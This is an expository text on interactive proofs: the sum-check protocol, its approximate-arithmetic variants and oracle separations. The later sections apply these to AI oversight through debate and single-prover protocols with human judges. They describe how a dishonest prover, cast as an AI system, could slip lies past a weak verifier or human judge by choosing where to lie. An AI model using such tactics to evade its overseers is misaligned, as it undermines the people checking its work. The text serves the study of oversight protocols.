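| At most k terms per clause: more than half | P for k ≤ 3, NP-complete for k ≥ 4 | Linear time |

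## Proving an exact count to a weak verifier

For formulas and circuits in general, no known efficient algorithm can tell whether exactly half of the inputs are solutions or one more than half. A verifier can still find out by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover using the sum-check protocol, which proves the exact count. The hashing protocol wouldn't work here, because it needs the two counts to differ by a large enough factor. Sum-check grew out of a method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). Its verifier does the same amount of work whether the margin is a single solution or a sixth of all inputs.

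### Turning the formula into a polynomial

The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) requires x₃ when x₁ is true and x₂ when x₁ is false, so it is the three-bit circuit from the beginning with the last two inputs swapped. Its 4 solutions, 010, 011, 101 and 111, are exactly half of the 8 possible assignments.

We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace each logical operation with arithmetic. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. The first clause turns into x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the second into 1 − x₁ + x₁x₃, so the whole formula becomes

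g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

This polynomial is 1 on the four solutions and 0 on the other four assignments, so its values over all eight assignments add up to the number of solutions. Theorists call the translation arithmetization. Wu's *The sum-check protocol* presents it as the main new tool behind interactive proofs for counting.

Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x₁ is 10 or 57. Such values have no logical meaning, but the proof depends on them. To keep the numbers short, we calculate in a finite field. Here the field is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and we replace every result with its remainder after division by 101. In this field 60 + 50 is 9, and 100 acts as −1. Because 101 is prime, we can also divide by anything except 0. One half is 51, since 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves remainder 1.

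The field has to be larger than the largest possible count, or two different counts could correspond to the same field element. With three variables the count is at most 8, so 101 elements are plenty. With 100 variables the field's size must be a prime above 2¹⁰⁰.

The degree of the polynomial also matters. A variable's degree is at most the number of times it occurs in the formula, so x₁ has degree 2 here, and x₂ and x₃ have degree 1. If we arithmetized a circuit directly, the degree could grow exponentially with the circuit's depth, because a gate whose output feeds both inputs of the next gate can double the degree. A hundred such layers would give a degree of 2¹⁰⁰. The formula φ from the PP-completeness proof, which has one variable per gate, avoids this growth and has the same number of solutions as the circuit.

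### The protocol

The prover first states the count K. Each round then removes one variable from the sum:

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up g over all 0/1 values of the other variables, and sends the result as a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s₁ is not too high and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K. It then picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
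3. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, x₃) over the 0/1 values of x₂ and x₃ is s₁(r₁). Both parties treat x₂ in the same way, and then x₃.
4. After the last round, the remaining claim is that g(r₁, r₂, r₃) equals a certain number. The verifier calculates g at this one point and accepts if the numbers match.

In the example, summing the first factor over x₂ gives 1 + x₁, and summing the second over x₃ gives 2 − x₁. The true first message is therefore (1 + X)(2 − X) = 2 + X − X². It equals 2 at both X = 0 and X = 1, because two solutions have x₁ false and two have x₁ true. These values add up to 4, the number of solutions. An honest prover passes every check, whatever the verifier picks.

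### A lie in three rounds

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the formula has 5 solutions, which would be more than half of the assignments. It can't send 2 + X − X², because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and the verifier would reject. It has to send another polynomial of degree at most 2, such as 2 + 2X − X², whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3.

The verifier doesn't know the true polynomial, so it sees nothing wrong with the message. The verifier picks 10, where the prover's polynomial equals 2 + 20 − 100 = −78, which is 23 in the field. The true value is 13. The prover is now committed to a false claim about a smaller sum, and it has to lie again in the second round to defend it.

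| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Random element | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2X − X² | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 + 72X | 21 + 82X | 3 | 35 | 65 |
| 3 | 52 + 32X | 52 + 62X | 20 | 86 | 80 |

Each of the prover's polynomials passes the sum test. In the second round, for example, 21 + 82X has the values 21 and 2 at 0 and 1, which add up to the 23 claimed before. After the third round, the verifier has to calculate g(10, 3, 20) itself. It gets (−17) × 191, which is 86 in the field, and rejects because the prover's messages imply 80.

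The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round. The prover's polynomial and the true one both equal 2 there, so the false claim would have turned into a true one, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Over the three rounds, the prover's polynomials differ from the true ones by X, 10X and 30X, and each difference is zero only at 0. This prover escapes if the verifier picks 0 in at least one round, which happens 2.9% of the time.

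A cleverer liar sends 28 + 13X + 37X² first. Its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 5, and it agrees with the true polynomial at both 2 and 3. It can't agree anywhere else, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two elements of a field. In each later round, the degree is 1, so there is at most one lucky element. The liar's chance of success is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101, or just under 4%, whatever strategy the liar uses.

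The verifier has to pick its random elements from the whole field. If it picked only 0s and 1s, it would test g on a single random assignment, which is no better than sampling. The prover in the table could then put its whole error on the assignment 111 and be caught only one time in eight. With 100 variables, the chance of catching it would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Arithmetization spreads the error out, so a false claim about one assignment in 2¹⁰⁰ leads to wrong values at almost every point of the field.

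### The error bound and the verifier's work

In general, let g have v variables, each of degree at most d, and let the field have |F| elements. A false claim can become true only in a round where the verifier happens to pick an element on which the false and true polynomials agree. That has probability at most d/|F| in each round. As *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains, adding these probabilities over the rounds gives the standard bound:

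chance of accepting a false count ≤ vd/|F|.

For the example, this bound is 6/101. Using each variable's own degree gives the lower figure of 4/101. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) notes that following the lie from round to round tightens the bound further. In the example, the best possible liar escapes detection with probability 1 − (99 × 100 × 100)/101³, or 3.91%.

The bound becomes tiny for larger formulas because the field has to be large anyway. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 400 three-term clauses, and each variable occurs 12 times. With a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

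The verifier needs only a few thousand multiplications of 101-bit numbers for this formula. In each round it receives a polynomial as 13 coefficients of about 101 bits each, and evaluates it at 0, at 1 and at the verifier's random element. The coefficients total some 16 kilobytes over all the rounds. At the end the verifier substitutes 100 field elements into the 400 clauses and multiplies the results. It never multiplies out the formula's polynomial, which could have an enormous number of terms. The prover does much more work, since it must add up exponentially many values.

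None of these figures depends on the margin, whereas sampling at a margin of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 4 × 10⁶⁰ runs.

### From counts to everything in polynomial memory

To prove the answer to a PP question, the prover therefore states how many solutions φ has and proves that count by sum-check. The verifier then compares the count with the threshold. The formula needs no padding to move the threshold to one half. This works for both yes and no answers because the prover proves the count itself.

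Lund and colleagues stated the more general result that every problem in P^#P has an interactive proof. The verifier runs the polynomial-time program itself and asks the prover for the number and a proof whenever the program needs a count. By Toda's theorem, these problems include the whole polynomial hierarchy.

Their own protocol proved the value of a permanent instead of the number of solutions of a formula. This is enough because the permanent is #P-complete. The permanent of an r × r matrix is a weighted sum of the permanents of r smaller matrices. The prover states the value of each, and if their weighted sum gives a false value for the original permanent, at least one of them is false. The verifier doesn't know which, so it merges the claims two at a time. For two matrices C and D, the permanent of C + X(D − C) is a polynomial in X of degree at most r, equal to the permanent of C at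 X = 0 and that of D at X = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks its values at 0 and 1 against the two claims. The verifier then picks a random a and replaces the pair with the single matrix C + a(D − C). These steps repeat until only a 1 × 1 matrix is left, whose permanent the verifier can read off. For an N × N matrix, the chance of accepting a false value is below N³/p, where p is a prime above N!. With N = 20, that is less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

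The version for formulas came soon afterwards, from Babai and Fortnow and from Adi Shamir. Babai recounts the events in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. Nisan announced by e-mail on 27 November 1989 that permanents have interactive proofs with several provers. The proof with a single prover followed on 13 December, and Shamir sent a message with the subject "IP=PSPACE" on 26 December.

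IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains PP, since a program can try every input, reusing the same memory for each, and keep a running count. It also contains IP, because a program can go through all possible conversations and work out the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier. Shamir proved that every PSPACE problem also has an interactive proof.

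He started from formulas with any number of alternating "for all" and "there is" quantifiers. Arithmetization turns a condition such as "x and y differ" into a polynomial, here x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they are equal. It then turns "there is" into a sum over 0 and 1 and "for all" into a product over the same values. The statement is true exactly when the result is not zero.

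- "For every x there is a y that differs from it" is true. The sum over y is 1 for either x, and the product of the two sums is 1.
- "There is a y that differs from every x" is false. The product over x is y(1 − y), which is 0 for both values of y.

In the second case, the product raised the degree in y from 1 to 2. With a hundred "for all" quantifiers, the degree could reach 2¹⁰⁰, making the prover's messages too long for the verifier to read. Shamir avoided this by repeatedly renaming the variables so that none passes through more than two products. The values can also have exponentially many digits, so the prover first names a prime of manageable length that doesn't divide the final value, and both parties calculate with remainders modulo that prime.

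Lund and colleagues recall that theorists had thought interactive proofs reached little further than NP, so these results were a surprise. There was even an oracle relative to which interactive proofs couldn't show that a formula has no solution. That oracle ruled out any argument that relativizes, but the new algebraic methods don't relativize. These interactive proofs seem to need many rounds. Sum-check takes one round per variable, and if a fixed number of rounds were enough for every formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, by the theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos.

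An untrusted program for computing permanents can also serve as the prover, because an honest prover only has to compute permanents of other matrices. Running the verifier against the program either confirms the value for the matrix in question or shows that the program gets some permanent wrong.

### Why rounding breaks the test

Suppose the verifier allows the first sum to be off by 1. The prover claims 5 solutions when there are only 4, and sends the true polynomial, 2 + X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which is within the tolerance. Every later message is honest, so the verifier always accepts the false claim. To distinguish counts that differ by one, the verifier must therefore require the first sum to match exactly.

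The verifier can't safely tolerate a small error in the final check either. In the table above, the error in the claimed value starts at 1 and becomes 10, then 30, then −6, so a verifier that accepted a final difference of up to 6 would have been fooled. The field has no useful notion of "nearly equal", because multiplication can turn an error of 1 into any other nonzero element. An honest prover who rounds has the same problem. If a slip adds 1 to the coefficient of X in the first message, the prover sends 2 + 2X − X², exactly as the liar did.

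The protocol is also valid over the real numbers if both parties calculate exactly, since a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros there too. Small errors would stay recognizable, but the exact values would become very long. With 100 variables of degree 12 and an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, they would have on the order of 48,000 binary digits.

If the parties round, a lying prover can halve its error each round. It claims 5 and sends 2.5 + X − X², which equals 2.5 at both 0 and 1 and is too large by 0.5 everywhere. In the next round it adds 0.25 to the true polynomial, and in the last round 0.125. Whatever values the verifier picks, the final number is off by only 1/8. With n variables it is off by 2⁻ⁿ, the same fraction that made sampling infeasible. A verifier whose last check tolerates an error of that size will always accept the false claim.

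In the field of 101 elements, the same strategy is the worst a liar can choose. One half is 51, one quarter is 76 and one eighth is 38, so halving the error does not make it meaningfully smaller. The error also never becomes 0, so the verifier always detects it.

With rounded numbers, a liar can do even better than halving the error. In the approximate protocols, the verifier often picks complex numbers on the unit circle, the points at distance 1 from zero. Suppose the prover's polynomial is too large by (1 + X)/3. This difference is 1/3 at 0 and 2/3 at 1, so it adds up to the required error of 1. At a random point on the circle, its size is below 0.1 almost one time in ten. A lucky pick can therefore remove 90% of the error in one round, and many moderately lucky picks can shrink it gradually, which can't happen in a finite field because each round there either leaves an error or removes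 it completely.

### Sum-check with approximate arithmetic

Much computation, including machine learning, uses rounded numbers, and the same program can give slightly different results on two runs on the same graphics processor. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, therefore designed a version of the protocol for claims that a sum is approximately H. The first check allows a small difference δ. To deal with the halving strategy, this allowance halves each round, reaching δ/2ᵛ in the last check.

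For the luckier kind of liar, they needed a replacement for the fact that a polynomial has few zeros. They took it from approximation theory. If a polynomial of low degree is large somewhere on the unit circle, it can be very small only on a short part of the circle. Let Δ be the error in the prover's original claim. If the verifier picks its random points from a set S, it accepts with probability at most about

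vd/|S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where c is roughly 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term is the classical bound. The second is the price of approximation, and it is small only if δ is far smaller than Δ.

Bitan and colleagues work out an example in which a data owner wants to show that two large data sets on separate servers are almost uncorrelated. The example has 2³⁰ terms, 30 variables and degree 2. To catch a false claim at least half the time, the allowance δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times smaller than the error Δ. To keep the probability of missing a false claim below 2⁻³⁰, δ has to be 2²²⁷ times smaller than Δ.

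The same figures apply to a formula with 30 variables that each occur at most twice. If exactly half of its assignments are solutions, a claimed count that is off by one can change the verdict, so Δ is 1. The first check can then allow an error of 2⁻¹¹¹ and the last one 2⁻¹⁴¹. So the approximate protocol can detect a difference of one solution in 2³⁰ assignments, but only if both parties calculate to well over 100 binary places.

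A gap helps little here. With a guaranteed margin of 1/6, a false verdict requires a count that is off by about 2²⁷ solutions, so the allowance in the first check can grow by that factor, from 2⁻¹¹¹ to about 2⁻⁸⁴. Sampling would settle the same question with 83 runs. But each time the margin is halved, the approximate protocol needs only one more binary digit, while sampling needs four times as many runs.

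The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables times the degree. According to the general bound, the formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses would need between 2,500 and 3,000 bits for a 50% chance of catching a false count that is off by one. The exact protocol, which uses a finite field, needs 101-bit numbers and misses such a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷, so it is the better choice for an exact count. Bitan and colleagues recommend their method for numerical work, where the correct answer is only approximate and the prover can avoid translating everything into field arithmetic.

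Part of this precision is unavoidable. 64-bit floating-point numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so with well over 50 variables, the halving strategy alone shrinks a one-solution lie below the rounding error. Software can join several machine words into longer numbers, but these numbers have to get longer as the formula grows.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from sums to whole circuits that add and multiply complex numbers. The prover claims that a circuit's output is y, and the verifier works backwards from the output to the input, with a sum-check for each layer. The verifier must accept if y is within Δ₀ of the true output and should reject if y is more than Δ away, where Δ₀ is smaller than Δ. If the error is between Δ₀ and Δ, the verifier may do either. This is a promise problem, like the gapped threshold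 question, except that the gap is in the accuracy of the claim.

The ratio of Δ to Δ₀ has to be large because the error in a false claim can shrink at every step. Das and colleagues bound how much it shrinks with a lemma about random points on the unit circle. For a degree-2 polynomial, for instance, at most about 0.2% of the points give a value below a millionth of the maximum. They then set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check, so that a large enough error at the output can very probably still be detected at the input. The number of extra binary digits grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

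They also prove that rounded arithmetic can handle every problem in PSPACE, including every exact threshold question. For a program with limited memory, they construct an enormous but very regular circuit that computes whether the program can reach an accepting state. Every gate has the value −1, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single extra solution can therefore change the output from 0 to 1, and a tolerance of Δ = 1/4 is enough to distinguish the two outputs. The intermediate calculations still need a number of digits that grows polynomially with the program's memory.

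## Why bounded debaters and human judges cannot use that proof

Sum-check keeps the verifier's work small by leaving the counting to the prover, which is reasonable if the prover has unlimited computing power. In AI oversight, whether one system defends its answer or two systems debate, each system is limited to feasible computations and the judge may be a person. The limit on computation is a problem from the first message on, and having a human judge creates another problem in the last step.

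### The honest prover has to count

For the formula with three variables, the honest prover's first message was 2 + X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 are the numbers of solutions with x₁ false and with x₁ true, so anyone who can produce this message can count the solutions by adding the two values. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) describes the direct way to compute the first message. If the formula's polynomial has v variables of degree d, this method evaluates it at (d + 1) × 2ᵛ⁻¹ points. With 100 variables of degree 12, that would take about 260 trillion years at a billion evaluations per second.

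No other protocol can avoid the problem. Suppose the exact threshold question had an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. A single program could then run both the prover and the verifier and answer the question in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, by checking whether the verifier accepts. Goldreich points out that only BPP problems can have such proofs, even if the proofs only have to be sound against cheating provers with limited computing power. An efficient honest prover for the exact threshold question would therefore make PP equal to BPP.

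In sum-check, the prover may have to count solutions even when the statement is obvious. For example, the formula x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ψ, where ψ is any formula in the other variables, clearly has no solutions. Its polynomial is x₁(1 − x₁) times the polynomial of ψ, so the honest prover's first message is X(1 − X) times the number of solutions of ψ, which the prover has to count. Lund and colleagues asked whether some other protocol could prove that a formula has no solutions while requiring the prover only to decide whether formulas have solutions.

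For many polynomial-time computations, by contrast, the prover can be efficient too. This uses a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents as an extension of sum-check. If the threshold question has a guaranteed margin of 1/6, the verifier can answer it from 83 samples without a prover.

### A human judgment has no value at 10

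Now suppose the prover has unlimited power but the formula contains a human judgment. In the example from the last section, we replace the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ with a person's answer H(x₁, x₂) to one of four questions, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The person answers no to question 00 and yes to the others, so the formula has the same four solutions as before. At the end of the protocol, the verifier has to calculate g(10, 3, 20), which requires H(10, 3), but none of the four questions is numbered (10, 3).

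We can define a value for H(10, 3) by choosing a polynomial that agrees with the person's four answers. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ does, and at (10, 3) it equals −17, which is 84 in the field with 101 elements. But this value depends on all four answers. If the person had answered no to question 11, it would be 54. If each question's number had 100 bits, the value would depend on all 2¹⁰⁰ answers, unless one of the verifier's random elements happened to be 0 or 1.

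The verifier can't rely on the prover for the value of H(10, 3) either. The liar in the last section had to claim that g(10, 3, 20) is 80, when it is 86. If the verifier accepts the prover's value for H(10, 3), the liar can report 57 instead of 84 and pass the final check.

If we could write a person's judgment as a circuit, we could give each gate its own variable, as in φ, and use sum-check after all. But we can only ask people questions, which is the situation an oracle models. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore argues that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, meaning that it should still hold when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) start from this requirement in *How to Avoid Debate*.

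The team calls this requirement a heuristic. They do not define exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and someone may find a way to apply one. The requirement also assumes that nobody can write down the judge's reasoning. That assumption fails if the judge is a small AI model with known weights, because we can write its computation as a circuit. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because the oracle represents the limits of human judgment but not those of the AI debaters.

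Sampling relativizes, meaning it still works when programs can consult a person, because the verifier can pass a program's questions on to the person and Hoeffding's bound stays the same. In the early 1990s, Fortnow noted in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that nearly all results in the field relativize, including Toda's theorem and the closure of PP under AND, and that interactive proofs were the main exception. So when programs consult people, the exact threshold question remains as hard as before, but the known interactive proof of its answer no longer works.

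### Oracles that defeat every prover

The class coNP contains the complements of NP problems, such as deciding whether a circuit accepts no input. *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (Sipser and Fortnow, 1988) constructs an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof.

The idea behind such oracles is to change a single answer. Suppose an oracle answers no to every 100-bit string, and a prover convinces a verifier of this. If the verifier makes a million queries, at least one string has a probability below 10⁻²⁴ of being queried. We change the oracle's answer on that string to yes. The claim is now false, but a prover who sends the same replies as before will convince the verifier almost as often. Repeating this for each verifier in turn, with longer and longer strings, gives a single oracle on which every verifier fails.

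The two oracles also give an exact threshold question with a tiny margin. Suppose a program flips a coin and accepts on heads. On tails, it queries the oracle on a random 100-bit string and accepts if the answer is yes. Its acceptance probability is exactly 1/2 with the first oracle and 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰¹ with the second. A prover can easily show that the probability is above 1/2 by naming the string that gets a yes, but can't show that the probability is not above 1/2.

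The proof that PP contains coNP only adds a coin flip and swaps "accept" and "reject", so it works relative to every oracle. Relative to Sipser and Fortnow's oracle, some problems in coNP, and therefore in PP, have no interactive proofs.

According to Fortnow, the two authors conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. The 1989 protocol for the permanent disproved this. Lund and colleagues suggested why their proof does not carry over to worlds with oracles: the permanent is a fixed function, so it can't express counts that depend on the oracle.

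Sipser and Fortnow designed their oracle to defeat verifiers, but *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that IP also differs from PSPACE relative to a random oracle, where a fair coin decides each answer. The proof uses the question of whether an oracle answers yes to an odd number of n-bit strings, which a program with polynomial memory can answer by counting.

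To show that a given verifier fails, the proof groups the oracles into pairs that differ on only one string, which the verifier seldom queries. The claim "the number is odd" is true for one oracle in each pair and false for the other. If the verifier accepts the true claim with probability above 2/3, it accepts the false one with probability above 1/3, which is too often. The verifier is therefore wrong about at least one oracle in almost every pair, and right about at most two thirds of all oracles. The same happens for infinitely many string lengths, so the probability that the verifier is right for all of them is zero.

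A similar argument shows that coNP, and therefore PP, has problems without interactive proofs relative to almost every oracle.

These results depend on a gap between the verifier's own probabilities of accepting true and false claims. Chang and colleagues also defined IPP, a variant of interactive proofs in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false claims with probability below 1/2. IPP equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. For PP problems, such a verifier can ignore the prover and run the PP program itself, so the proof is no more useful than the program.

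Fortnow traced the failure of sum-check to the missing values of the oracle's polynomial at points other than 0 and 1. He showed that if the oracle also gives those values, IP equals PSPACE again, however complicated the original oracle was.

The oracle results rule out only protocols meant to work for any judge. Unlike a random oracle, a person who finds one drug trial convincing will probably judge a similar trial the same way, and a protocol might be able to exploit this.

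### Easy computations that consult an oracle

All these separations concern problems that are hard for the prover. A computation that puts a million questions to people and combines the answers by a simple rule is much easier. Without an oracle, a verifier can use an argument, which is a proof that is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power, to check a t-step computation in time that grows only as a power of log t.

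Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that this saving disappears with a random oracle. For any time limit t, some computations with about t steps have no argument in which the number of verifier queries grows more slowly than t, so the verifier saves little compared with repeating the computation. This holds even with several rounds of interaction.

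Barbara and colleagues' proof uses a computation whose result can be reversed by changing any one of t oracle answers, such as whether an odd number of a million answers are yes. The cheater runs the honest prover's program but reverses one oracle answer, so the program produces a convincing argument for the wrong result. A verifier that checks 10,000 of the million answers has only a 1% chance of finding the reversed one. This cheater needs no more computing power than the honest prover, so assuming that cheaters have limited computing power doesn't protect the verifier.

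They also proved that when a computation uses a hint from the prover, such as a solution to check, the prover's messages must in general be about as long as the computation, even if the verifier can make far more than t queries.

### Proofs that tolerate some wrong answers

The cheater's trick fails if no single answer can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the computation continues from the changed answers. Chen and colleagues wanted a protocol with a single prover because debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful.

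Their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists all the questions and answers, and sends the verifier a short hash of the list.
2. The prover shows that the computation outputs yes if the answers on the list are used. For this step it uses an argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.
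4. The verifier accepts if all the answers match and the other checks succeed.

The hash prevents the prover from changing the list after learning which entries the verifier picked. Kilian's argument doesn't need to relativize, because the answers are already on the list and the second step involves no oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)²ᐟᵋ, which is below 14%. Otherwise, robustness guarantees the output is correct.

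With ε = 0.01, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. The protocol's security depends on collision-resistant hash functions, for which no efficient program can find two inputs with the same hash.

Chen and colleagues also give a version secure against cheaters with unlimited computing power. It uses interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier needs about 1/ε queries. With d levels of dependence, it needs about d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the prover must also send a checksum of each level at the start. The verifier's running time now grows with the number of wrong answers the computation tolerates, multiplied by the depth of the circuit.

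### Robustness requires a margin

Suppose a computation asks 10,000 questions and outputs yes if more than half of the answers are yes. If 5,100 answers are yes, the margin is 0.01. Changing 100 of them to no leaves exactly half and reverses the output, so the computation tolerates just under 1% wrong answers. If exactly 5,000 answers are yes, changing a single no to yes reverses the output. For a majority vote, ε can therefore be no larger than the margin, to within one answer.

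The definition requires robustness on every input, so one input with a tiny margin excludes a computation, just as one input whose acceptance probability is between 1/3 and 2/3 violates the BPP condition.

With a guaranteed margin, the verifier could also sample the answers without a prover, but it would have to ask more questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to limit the chance of accepting a wrong majority verdict to 1%. The last column assumes that nobody breaks the hash function.

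| Margin | Sampling alone | Checking a prover's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 83 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |

When the margin ε shrinks by a factor of ten, checking a list takes only about ten times as many questions, not a hundred. No protocol with a single prover can do much better for every oracle. A cheater only has to change a share of the answers slightly larger than ε, and a verifier that asks far fewer than 1/ε questions will probably miss every changed answer.

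Bounded debaters and human judges still cannot answer the exact threshold question for a program with 100 random bits. Trying every random string would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ oracle calls, which is too many for any AI system. When the probability is closest to the threshold, the verifier would also have to check nearly all of those calls.

Chen and colleagues use the example of a long legal contract written by an AI model, in which every passage has to be correct. This condition is an AND, so a single wrong passage makes it false. If one passage out of 1,000 is wrong, 200 random checks miss it about 80% of the time.

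They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust, but they leave open how to make this idea precise. Redundancy helps with occasional human errors, but a dishonest prover can choose where to lie. If nine people judge each of the 1,000 passages, five false answers about one passage reverse the verdict. That is 5 out of 9,000 answers, an even smaller share than 1 out of 1,000.

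The honest prover also faces a practical difficulty because it needs the oracle's answers to all the questions on the list. If the oracle is a person, an AI system would have to predict most of these answers, and the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. With 200 checks, an honest system that mispredicts one answer in a thousand would fail about 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in experiments and call for research on which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

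### Oracles that are polynomials

Another protocol in the same paper doesn't require robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, and the verifier must be able to query it at any field element. The prover encodes the questions in a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in a polynomial F in the same way. An honest prover can choose F so that F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) for every field element z.

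The prover commits to both polynomials and shows that the answers in F lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks a random z, gets G(z) and F(z) from the prover, and makes a single oracle query to compare them. If any answer on the list is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, so they agree at only a tiny fraction of the points in the field. This protocol can therefore prove a majority verdict that depends on a single answer. Its security depends on the hardness of the short integer solution problem, which concerns finding short vectors in lattices.

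A human judge can't answer such queries, for the same reason that nobody could ask for H(10, 3). A database can be extended to a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random field element generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to read the whole database to calculate it.

In both protocols, the verifier also needs a description of the computation, including the rule that combines the answers. People have no such description when they ask an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

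## Two debaters who dispute an exact count

The verifier doesn't need field arithmetic if a second prover is trying to refute the first. The sum-check verifier uses a large field because random choices between 0 and 1 would usually miss the lie, but an opponent who knows where the lie is can choose 0 or 1 deliberately and trace it to a single input.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. The paper illustrates how much a weak judge can learn this way with a debate about how many primes have at most n bits. The same method settles how many inputs a circuit accepts.

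### Halving the inputs

1. Debater A states how many of the 2ⁿ inputs the circuit accepts.
2. A divides the inputs into those that start with 0 and those that start with 1, and states a count for each half. If the two counts do not add up to the total, A loses.
3. Debater B names the half whose count it disputes. A defends that count by dividing the half according to the next bit, and so on.
4. After n rounds, one input is left, with a claimed count of 0 or 1. The judge runs the circuit on this input, and A wins if the claim is correct.

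The three-bit circuit from the beginning accepts 001, 011, 110 and 111. Suppose A claims that it accepts five inputs, which would put the acceptance probability above one half.

| Round | Disputed inputs | A's count | A's split | True split | B names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 5 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 | inputs starting with 1 |
| 2 | starting with 1 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | inputs starting with 10 |
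| 3 | starting with 10 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 101 |

The judge runs the circuit on 101. The first bit is 1, so the circuit outputs the second bit, which is 0, and A loses. A could have put the extra input somewhere else, but B would have challenged the count there instead.

For any n, if A's total is correct, A can state the correct count for every half, so the last claim is correct and A wins whichever halves B names. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it is also wrong, and B names a wrong one. The same argument applies to that half, so the disputed count is wrong in every round, including the last, where the judge can see the error.

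To settle the exact threshold question, A argues that the probability is above one half and must open with a count above 2ⁿ⁻¹. If the answer is yes, A can open with the true count and win. If the answer is no, every count A may open with is false, so B can win. This holds however close the true count is to 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 100, the judge does 100 additions of numbers with at most 101 bits and runs the circuit once, whether A's count is off by one input or by a sixth of all inputs.

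### Human judgments inside the circuit

Because the judge only runs the circuit on an ordinary input, the circuit can contain calls to an oracle. In the formula with a person's answer H(x₁, x₂), the sum-check verifier needed the value of H(10, 3), a question that doesn't exist. The halving debate ends with an assignment such as 101, so the judge asks the person for H(1, 0), one of the four real questions. No step of the proof depends on the circuit's internal structure, so the proof holds relative to every oracle.

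The debate also works for the oracles that no prover could handle alone, because B can lead the judge to the one string for which the oracle returns yes.

### DEBATE = PSPACE

Irving and colleagues placed counting within a more general result. Every PSPACE question can be written as a formula with alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. A chooses the values of the "there is" variables and B those of the "for all" variables, in the order in which they appear, and the judge then evaluates the formula once. Take the two statements from the section on sum-check:

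- "For every x there is a y that differs from it." B picks x, A picks the other value for y, and A wins.
- "There is a y that differs from every x." A has to pick y first, B picks the same value for x, and B wins.

Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can work out which side wins when both play optimally, as it can for interactive proofs. Debates of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, relative to any oracle. With a fixed number of turns, they decide only problems in a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Chandra and co-authors, which used different terminology.

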